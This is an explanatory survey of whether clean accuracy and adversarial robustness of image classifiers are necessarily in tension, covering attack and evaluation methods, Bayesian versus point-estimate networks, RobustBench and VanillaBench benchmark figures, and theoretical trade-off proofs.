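# Whether accuracy and adversarial robustness are necessarily in tension, in Bayesian and frequentist models

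## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two kinds of model

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "7", to a picture. In the early 2010s researchers noticed that they could make good classifiers return the wrong label by changing the picture very slightly, often too slightly for a person to see. Such an altered picture is an adversarial example, and a classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it still labels pictures correctly despite such changes. The standard defence is to train on altered pictures. This works up to a point, but the resulting classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

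Researchers also disagree about Bayesian models, which average the predictions of many versions of a network instead of relying on one. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) reported in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that Bayesian networks can be both accurate and robust. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-ran the tests in *Attacking Bayes* and found no such advantage. Much of both disagreements is about what people measure and what they mean by "necessarily".

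### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, let the attacker choose any valid input within a distance ε of the original. This ε is the perturbation budget, and it has meaning only with a norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For pixel values from 0 to 1, Feng and colleagues use the customary ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

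Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, but 99% under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. A linear model scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, so an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the most harmful direction changes the score by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The change in score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

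For logistic regression the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so 1% really is the robust accuracy. For a deep network nobody can check every perturbation, and researchers fall back on attacks that search for a bad one. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss L (a measure of how wrong the model is) with respect to the input x, keeps only the signs, and takes a single step of size ε:

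x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the true label. FGSM is cheap, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its inventors designed it for speed and not for finding the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α, and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget (the projection Π):

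xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

That turned out to be too hopeful, at least for PGD as people ran it. Croce and Hein traced its failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and the attack stalls. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant changes none of its decisions but can make the attack work again. To fix these problems, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (one with the cross-entropy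 loss, one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores), FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack figure beside the best known one.

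Adversarial training builds the attack into the fitting of the model. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss on the training inputs. Mądry and colleagues replace each input's loss with the worst loss in its neighbourhood:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of ( maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately in practice. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs.

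### Robust error is clean error plus boundary error

Take any test input with its true label. Either the model gets it wrong as it stands; or the model gets it right, but some allowed perturbation flips the answer; or the model gets it right and no allowed perturbation does. The attacker may also leave the input alone, so an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a robust error too. Robust errors are therefore the already wrong inputs together with the right but flippable ones, and no input falls into both groups. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

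R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

where R_nat is the clean error and R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. (They went on to build a training loss, TRADES, that puts a weight between the two terms.)

By definition, a model's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy, so a gap between the two does not by itself show a trade-off. If one model has 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, another might still reach 95% and 70%. There is a trade-off only if no single model has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy.

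Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which this happens. The inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, which is cut into stripes of width ε, and the true label alternates from stripe to stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no clean errors, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the boundary error is 100% and the robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean accuracy of 50%. An attacker cannot change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 50%, which is the highest possible on this problem.

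In this example, however, when the attacker pushes an input into the next stripe, the true label changes and the striped classifier reports the new label correctly. This still counts as a mistake under robust accuracy, which is measured against the label of the original input. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the true class and "irrelevant" if it does not. With photographs and small budgets, people generally assume that all allowed perturbations are irrelevant. Any proof of a trade-off is worth checking for reliance on relevant perturbations, since a proof that needs them has much less to do with imperceptible changes to a photograph.

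### Stability is a different measurement

Some studies use "robustness" to mean stability, which is how little a model's output changes when the input changes, whether or not the output is correct. Liu defines the two measures separately. "Robustness accuracy" compares the model's answer on the perturbed input with the true label, while "prediction-change robustness" compares it with the model's answer on the original input.

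The always-"positive" classifier shows why the difference matters. On data with two equally common classes it is perfectly stable and only 50% accurate.

Stability does carry some information. The boundary error cannot exceed the share of inputs whose predicted label an attacker can flip, so a model with 95% clean accuracy whose label survives every allowed perturbation on 95% of inputs has a robust accuracy of at least 90%. But this needs a count of flipped labels under the worst perturbation, and studies often measure something weaker. Liu derives an equation for a given perturbation, with balanced data and a classifier that predicts each class equally often. For two classes it amounts to

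perturbed accuracy = A · S + (1 − A)(1 − S)

with A the clean accuracy and S the stability. The second term credits the model with wrong answers that the perturbation happens to put right. That is reasonable for random noise. An attacker would simply leave those inputs alone. The products also treat a flip as equally likely on right and wrong answers, and an attacker has no reason to respect that either.

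In their main comparison of accuracy and robustness, which covers more than a thousand networks, Bortolussi and colleagues measure robustness as stability. They record the largest change in any predicted class probability after an FGSM attack and average it over the test inputs. Their definition of an adversarial example likewise depends only on whether the prediction changes. A constant classifier would therefore get a perfect score, as would any model that assigned nearly equal probabilities to all classes everywhere. The measure can also miss changed predictions, since a model that moves from 51% to 49% on the correct class changes its answer but hardly changes its probabilities. A separate, smaller comparison in the same paper counts failed attacks and is more relevant to robust accuracy.

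### One fitted network, or an average over many

Ordinary training finds the single setting of the parameters that fits the data best. The result is a point-estimate model, the usual frequentist kind, and nearly every neural network in use is one.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) starts from a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the network's weights w before it has seen any data. The likelihood p(D|w) expresses how well a network with weights w accounts for the data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

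p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) · p(w)

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) classifies a new input by averaging the predictions from all possible settings of its weights, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is called the posterior predictive mean. Nobody can compute it exactly, so in practice one draws M sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions. Feng and colleagues treat a point-estimate model as the special case in which all the probability is on one setting of the weights. They define a BNN's robust accuracy as how often the averaged prediction gives the correct class after an attacker perturbs the input. Averaging makes robust accuracy harder to measure correctly, particularly because of gradient masking, in which the attack lacks informative gradients and a vulnerable model therefore looks robust.

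The results then depend on how one draws from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records where it goes. If run for long enough, it yields draws from the exact posterior, but this takes a great deal of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips, and one draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

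Even then, the result can hardly be called exact for large networks, though HMC is the best reference available. By a standard diagnostic, separate HMC runs agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly not converged. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined samples from the same project and found that the runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image.

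Variational inference (VI) needs less computation. It takes a simple family of distributions, commonly an independent Gaussian for every weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. The choice of family limits how good the approximation can be, and VI often makes the spread too narrow, so the BNN behaves rather like a point-estimate model. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, needs even less computation. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that it can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on at prediction time and averages several passes. The literature uses "Bayesian neural network" for all of these, and a result for one need not hold for another.

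### "Bayes-optimal" does not mean "Bayesian"

The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible clean error for a known data distribution because it picks the more probable label at every point. It has no prior or posterior over weights, and a point-estimate network could in principle match it. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), for example, fits a statistical model that generates digit images, then uses the model's probabilities to calculate the boundary error of Bayes-optimal classifiers. This experiment does not test Bayesian neural networks. A theorem showing that the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile applies to the most accurate classifier, however it was trained.

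The striped classifier above is Bayes-optimal and has zero robust accuracy, but *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover the whole input space. The two results are compatible because the textbook's definition of an adversarial example excludes perturbations that change the true class. If the data leave gaps, as photographs surely do among all possible pixel grids, even a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples in the textbook's sense, because its predictions in the gaps are unconstrained.

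The word "robust" has another meaning in Bayesian statistics. When Izmailov and colleagues call the performance of their networks "robust to the choice of prior scale", they mean that it hardly changes with a wider or narrower prior. This property is separate from robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Four readings of "necessarily"

The strictest claim is that even with the true distribution of the data, unlimited examples and unlimited computing power, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy must give up some clean accuracy. Without an attacker, the optimum is the Bayes-optimal classifier. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the optimum with an attacker may differ considerably. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives lower bounds on robust error that hold for every function from inputs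 to labels, including a BNN's averaged prediction. These bounds don't establish a trade-off, because they can limit every classifier's robust accuracy without forcing the most robust one to be less accurate on clean inputs. There may also be several equally robust optima. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which they differ in clean error, so choosing the one with the lowest clean error would reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

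A weaker claim is that the trade-off holds for any learner with finite data. A classifier that does well on both measures may exist, but the training set may be too small to identify it. In Liu's terms this is estimation error, the loss from having a sample instead of the distribution. More data would shrink the trade-off and eventually remove it.

The tension may also arise because the model is too small. Liu would class this as approximation error, meaning that the best classifier lies outside the set of functions the model can represent. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and also give different points different labels. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered inputs, presumably because the decision boundary has to bend around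 a whole neighbourhood of each input. If model size is the cause, a large enough model would avoid the tension.

The weakest claim concerns only current training methods. A network with enough hidden units can represent practically any function, including one that is both robust and accurate, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that training will find it. A drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training is direct evidence for a trade-off in this weakest sense. The drop alone does not identify the cause, because a bad training method, too little data, too small a network and a real limit in the data distribution would all produce it.

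## What benchmark results show about the cost of robustness

Papers on robust classifiers usually report a model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. They seldom report the accuracy of an ordinary model, trained without adversarial inputs, on the same unaltered images. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% therefore can't tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by two points or ten. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this difference for 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench by subtracting an ordinary reference model's accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy.

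The models belong to four tracks, each defined by a dataset and a perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 appears twice, with an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 budget. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same small size but in 100 classes instead of ten, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last three columns give the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same or a related architecture | Behind the same architecture only |
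|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Robust models have lower average clean accuracy in every comparison, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the reference used. Several figure captions in the paper disagree with its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, which can't be right if their mean is 87.5%.

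### Choosing an ordinary model to compare with

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy someone could have gained by ignoring attackers. The gap is a poor measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models differ from the robust ones in many other ways. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model is CoCa, a large model with 91.0% accuracy that was also trained on captioned images from outside ImageNet, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Bunzel also calculated the reference scores without models that used additional data, but the top score stayed exactly the same on all three datasets, so CoCa was apparently not excluded.

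The ImageNet gap falls from 17.9 to 9.5 points when measured against the median ordinary model. But the models used to calculate that median include some with accuracy as low as 38.1%, because some learned from only one or a few examples.

Comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, but the estimate still depends on who trained the ordinary network and how well. WideResNet-28-10, a common design with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width, is an example. Bunzel reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the ordinary version, a figure from the article that introduced the design. The ordinary version on *RobustBench*, a model collection maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gets 94.78%. The most accurate robust version on the collection's ℓ2 track has 95.16% clean and 83.68% robust accuracy. Its clean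 accuracy is 0.84 points lower than the first ordinary network's and 0.38 points higher than the second's, so whether this model shows any loss depends on which one it is compared with.

On the ℓ∞ track, the most accurate robust WideResNet-28-10 has 93.69% clean accuracy, below both references. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 in the same collection has 76.52% clean accuracy, while the best robust ResNet-50 has 64.02% clean accuracy and 35% robust accuracy. Differences in how people train ordinary networks are unlikely to explain this 12.5-point gap in clean accuracy. If anything, the ImageNet references understate the gap, because Bunzel took the weights from the original training recipes although improved ones were available.

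The robust and ordinary models also differ in their training data. The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the 50,000 real ones, and RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data. An ordinary network might also improve with the synthetic images, in which case the gap between models trained on the same data would be larger than the measured one. *VanillaBench* does not compare models trained on the same data in this way.

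### Proxies, and a probable mistake on CIFAR-100

Of the 184 models that Bunzel could match by architecture, 94 had no published accuracy for an ordinary version, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related design. For WideResNet-70-16, which several of the best robust models use, the substitute was WideResNet-40-8, with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, and WideResNet-70-16 is much bigger than either, so the substitute figure is probably too low and makes the robust models look better than they should.

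The choice of baseline matters for the claim that two robust models beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. The 0.40-point gap is consistent with comparing a robust WideResNet-70-16, at 95.74% clean accuracy, to a stand-in baseline at 95.34%. Two other robust models with this architecture, at 95.54% and 95.51%, also beat the stand-in, so the paper's count of two is too low. All three are below 96.0%. Among ℓ2 models with an exactly matched baseline, the best is 0.84 points behind that baseline. The ImageNet model is counted as an exact match, but so is every other ImageNet model in the survey, including some with modified architectures.

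On CIFAR-100, the same stand-in seems to have caused an error in the other direction. Bunzel puts the most robust model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points behind its baseline. The largest gap is 34.48 points, for a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy. Both gaps imply a baseline of 95.34%, which is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so 95.34% is not believable for a similar model. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points for exact matches is the better estimate, though it comes from only ten models.

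### The most robust models

An average over a whole leaderboard includes models that failed to become robust. Four of the 98 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list have robust accuracy below 2%, so they gained almost no robustness for any clean accuracy they lost. One of them, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean and 1.35% robust accuracy, appears to have the smallest exact-architecture gap on that track, at 2.18 points. At the other extreme, a small network designed for a mathematical guarantee of robustness has 44.73% clean accuracy.

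The ten most robust models on each track are a better guide to what current methods can do. They trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 5.7 with the ℓ2 budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Extra data probably explain part of each gap, because the best ordinary models, including CoCa on ImageNet, learned from huge outside image collections.

Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, the latter measured with AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced an operation that is added to a trained network and removes small deviations of its internal features from their averages. This operation blocks some of the gradients an attack needs. A later, stronger attack replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, which lowered robust accuracy to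 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy and ranks first on RobustBench.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the network that MeanSparse was meant to improve. *MeanSparse* did include an attack designed around the operation, which left a ResNet-18 with a gain of up to 3.7 points over the unmodified network. Such a gain evidently need not survive the next attack, and losing it is enough to change the order on a leaderboard where neighbouring entries differ by a point or two.

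In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list had no entry later than 2024, so neither the leaderboard nor *VanillaBench* shows how newer methods perform.

The benchmark results also provide little evidence about Bayesian models. Croce and colleagues accept only models whose predictions involve no randomness, because randomness often makes gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. A BNN that draws new weights for every prediction breaks this rule, so in practice the leaderboard covers point-estimate models.

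### An earlier survey of ordinary networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, looked for the trade-off in 18 well-known ImageNet networks, none designed to resist attacks. The networks range from AlexNet (2012), with 56.9% clean accuracy, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7%. Attacks succeed on nearly every image for such networks, so robust accuracy would hardly distinguish them, and Su and colleagues instead measured how large a perturbation the attacker needs. From a set of 1,000 images, they took those each network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that made the network return a randomly chosen wrong label.

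The most accurate networks needed the smallest changes. For the ℓ∞ norm the fitted relationship is

distance = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

Halving a network's clean error thus lowers the distance by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The trend remained when Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly. Accurate networks therefore look fragile not only because their tests include harder images, which are left out of the tests of weaker networks that misclassify them.

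A bigger problem is that they fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier. A network is on this frontier if no other network in the set is both more accurate and more robust. Robustness has to fall as accuracy rises along any such frontier, because a network that beat another on both measures would exclude it from the frontier. The selection therefore guarantees a downward slope, and only the line's steepness and shape are findings. The line also can't hold in general, because it reaches a distance of zero at about 88% accuracy and ordinary ImageNet models have since reached 91%.

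The remaining networks fit the trade-off less well. MobileNet-0.50-160 is only about two points more accurate than AlexNet but is among the least robust. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks are slightly more robust under the ℓ∞ measure and usually more accurate. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more for robustness than size does. AlexNet and NASNet have very different architectures, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their robustness to accuracy.

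Later robust models do not fit this pattern. The top ImageNet entry in the collection of Croce and colleagues has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy under attack is higher than the clean accuracy of AlexNet, the most robust of the 18 networks. So the correlation held when people pursued accuracy alone, but it did not limit what they could achieve by training for both accuracy and robustness.

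*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) nevertheless proposes a general law under which accuracy and robustness limit each other, and presents the 18 networks as evidence for it. The results are consistent with such a law, but they are equally consistent with ordinary training not accounting for robustness and newer architectures happening to be more fragile.

### From a measured cost to a necessary one

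*VanillaBench* is better evidence than the 18 networks that robustness lowers clean accuracy, because its models were deliberately trained to be robust. When the architectures match exactly, the average drop is between 4 and 14 points, and the faults in the reference models are too small to explain all of it. Training a classifier with the leaderboard's methods will probably reduce its clean accuracy, particularly on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

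The leaderboard includes only classifiers that people have built, so it can support only the weakest reading of "necessarily", the one about current training methods. Its 186 entries also aren't independent, because most use some form of adversarial training, many share an architecture, and some are modifications of other entries. If the whole family of methods has a weakness, every classifier trained with them will have it. Researchers also compete to rank highly on robust accuracy, so they have a reason to give up clean accuracy whenever this slightly increases robustness.

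The cause of the larger losses on CIFAR-100 is also unclear. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class, so the losses could come from a shortage of data, in which case more data would help. They could also arise because 100 classes include more pairs that look alike, which more data wouldn't change. Separating these explanations requires a known data distribution or an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

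In the yearly averages in *VanillaBench*, the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary model of the same year shrank from 14.9 points in 2020 to 8.1 in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 30.0 to 13.7 on ImageNet. The longer CIFAR-10 series is less encouraging, since the gap was 6.4 points in 2018 and 6.3 in 2023. But the 2018 figure is unreliable because it comes from a single robust model, and its "best" ordinary model has 93.57% accuracy, less than the 96.0% that Bunzel elsewhere takes from a 2016 article.

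Even if the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust models shrank steadily, that would be weak evidence that it can disappear. Ordinary models have been at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 since 2020 and have almost no room to improve, so nearly any progress in robust training narrows the gap, but it could still level off above zero. The gap also doesn't measure how robust the models are. If a robust model matched the best ordinary one on clean images but had a robust accuracy of 74%, raising that to 90% might still require lower clean accuracy.

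Clean and robust accuracy have improved together, but they could still conflict near the limit of what is achievable. On the RobustBench list, the 2018 adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, while the current leader has 93.68% and 73.71%. The older network was clearly well short of the limit, and a model that far from it can improve on both measures whether or not they conflict there.

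## Data distributions for which the trade-off is proved

Benchmark results can't show how much of the lost clean accuracy is due to the data distribution. Theorists can work this out for a distribution they specify by calculating what the best classifiers achieve on it with unlimited data and computing power. A trade-off that remains under these conditions is necessary in the strictest sense, though only for that distribution.

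### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently of each other

The feature x₁ is strong because it matches the label most of the time. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean that has the same sign as the label but is only a small distance η from zero.

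The average of many weak features predicts the label better than the strong feature does, even though each weak feature alone is barely better than chance. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* by Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) use η = 10/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.1, so a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, while the average of all 10,000 has the right sign practically always. Tsipras and colleagues show that η = 3/√d is enough for this average to exceed 99% clean accuracy.

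An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class. In the example with 10,000 features, this takes a budget of 0.2, whereas changing the sign of the strong feature takes at least 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

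whenever ε is at least 2η. For p = 0.95 the cap is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that looks only at the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy, and also 95% robust accuracy as long as ε stays below 1.

The proof relies on conflicts, which are inputs whose strong feature indicates one class while their weak features are drawn from the other class's distribution. In unaltered data, the weak features are always drawn from the correct class's distribution, so conflicts occur only when the strong feature is wrong, on 5% of inputs. The attack shifts the weak features to the wrong class's distribution, so conflicts then occur whenever the strong feature is right, on 95% of inputs. The two kinds of conflict have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

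Let β be the probability that a classifier sides with the strong feature in a conflict, and α the probability that it answers against both when they agree. Then

clean error = pα + (1 − p)β

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)α + pβ

The features conflict in 5% of clean inputs and 95% of attacked inputs. A classifier that follows the strong feature in these cases is wrong on the clean inputs and right on the attacked ones, so it gains at most 95/5 = 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean error. Answering against both features when they agree gains much less. A stronger attack could only lower the robust accuracy further.

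A classifier with clean accuracy above p has robust accuracy below p because of the cap. If its clean accuracy is below p, its robust accuracy is too, since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore p, and any classifier that reaches it has a clean accuracy of exactly p, although the Bayes-optimal classifier has a clean accuracy above 99%.

The cap can fail when ε is too small to meet the condition. With η = 3/√d and ε = η/2, a classifier that averages the weak features has about 99.9% clean accuracy and 93% robust accuracy, far above the cap.

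Tsipras and colleagues also analyze a support vector machine (a linear classifier that tries to keep a margin between the classes) trained on this distribution. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training drops the weak features and gives clean and robust accuracy of p.

This second theorem applies only to linear classifiers, but the cap also holds for deep networks, because its proof uses only how often the classifier gives each answer. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the whole result as limited to linear classifiers, which wrongly implies that a more flexible model might escape the cap.

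### Alternating stripes

The striped example of Zhang and colleagues works in the same way. The Bayes-optimal classifier has a robust error of 1, compared with 1/2 for a constant classifier.

No classifier can have robust accuracy above 1/2 on the stripes. Each point in one stripe can be paired with the point exactly ε further on, in the next stripe. The two points have different labels, and the attacker can turn either into the other. A classifier that labels both correctly is therefore robust on neither. If it gives both the same label, it gets one wrong and can be robust only on the other. Robust accuracy on the stripes therefore cannot exceed the clean error δ. This is the cap of Tsipras and colleagues with p = 1/2, where the strong feature carries no information.

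With the stripes, the trade-off also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move an input by at most a quarter of a stripe's width, no classifier is more robust than the Bayes-optimal one, and the trade-off disappears. The Bayes-optimal classifier's robust accuracy is still below 100%, because some inputs lie close to a boundary wherever the boundaries are drawn.

### Gaussian classes and the effect of imbalance

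Both of these distributions look contrived, but *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) starts from one of the most common models in statistics. Inputs from the positive class scatter around a point μ and those from the negative class around −μ, both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A share π of inputs is positive. The attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, which is smaller than ‖μ‖.

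The Bayes-optimal classifier measures how far an input lies along the line from −μ to μ and answers "positive" beyond a threshold. The most robust classifier has the same form with a different threshold:

Bayes-optimal threshold = q / (2‖μ‖)

most robust threshold = q / (2(‖μ‖ − ε))

where q = ln((1 − π)/π) is zero for equally common classes and grows as the positive class becomes rarer.

Dobriban and colleagues first show that for any classifier, however complicated, some linear classifier has at least as high clean and robust accuracy. This is because the attacker in effect enlarges the region where a classifier errs by ε on all sides, and among regions of equal probability under a bell-shaped distribution, one bounded by a flat plane gains the least probability when enlarged. Against a linear classifier, the best attack pushes every input by ε straight towards the boundary, which has the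 same effect as moving each class centre ε closer to the other. The most robust classifier is therefore the one that would be most accurate without an attack if the class centres were that much closer.

When two classes overlap more, the input is less informative, so the best classifier relies more on which class is common, and its boundary moves towards the rare class. If the classes are equally common, the boundary stays in the middle, and the same classifier is best for both accuracy and robustness.

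Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive-class share of 20%. Their formulas give the following accuracies for this case and for two other class shares.

| Negative : positive | Most accurate classifier, clean / robust | Most robust classifier, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 84.1% / 69.1% | 84.1% / 69.1% |
| 80 : 20 | 88.8% / 79.2% | 86.3% / 81.4% |
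| 99 : 1 | 99.0% / 98.8% | 99.0% / 99.0% |

In the 80:20 case, making the classifier robust lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points. Clean accuracy falls from 62% to 35% on the rare class and rises from 95% to 99% on the common class. The gain in robust accuracy is also modest given that a classifier that always predicts "negative" has 80% clean and robust accuracy.

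Dobriban and colleagues describe the trade-off as growing with class imbalance. The distance between the two thresholds does grow, in proportion to q, but the loss of clean accuracy grows and then shrinks. At 99:1 the loss is only 0.05 points, because both classifiers label almost every input negative.

Nor does balance always remove the trade-off. With three classes in a row, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, the middle class occupies a slab between two thresholds. If the slab is narrower than 2ε, the attacker can push every input in it out of it, and a robust classifier does better to give up the middle class altogether. Take three equally common classes with neighbouring centres one standard deviation apart and ε = 0.25. By the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal classifier has 58.9% clean and 46.5% robust accuracy. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has 56.1% and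 51.6%. (They prove that dropping the class is the best choice only among classifiers with such thresholds. The comparison is enough to show that the most accurate classifier isn't the most robust one.)

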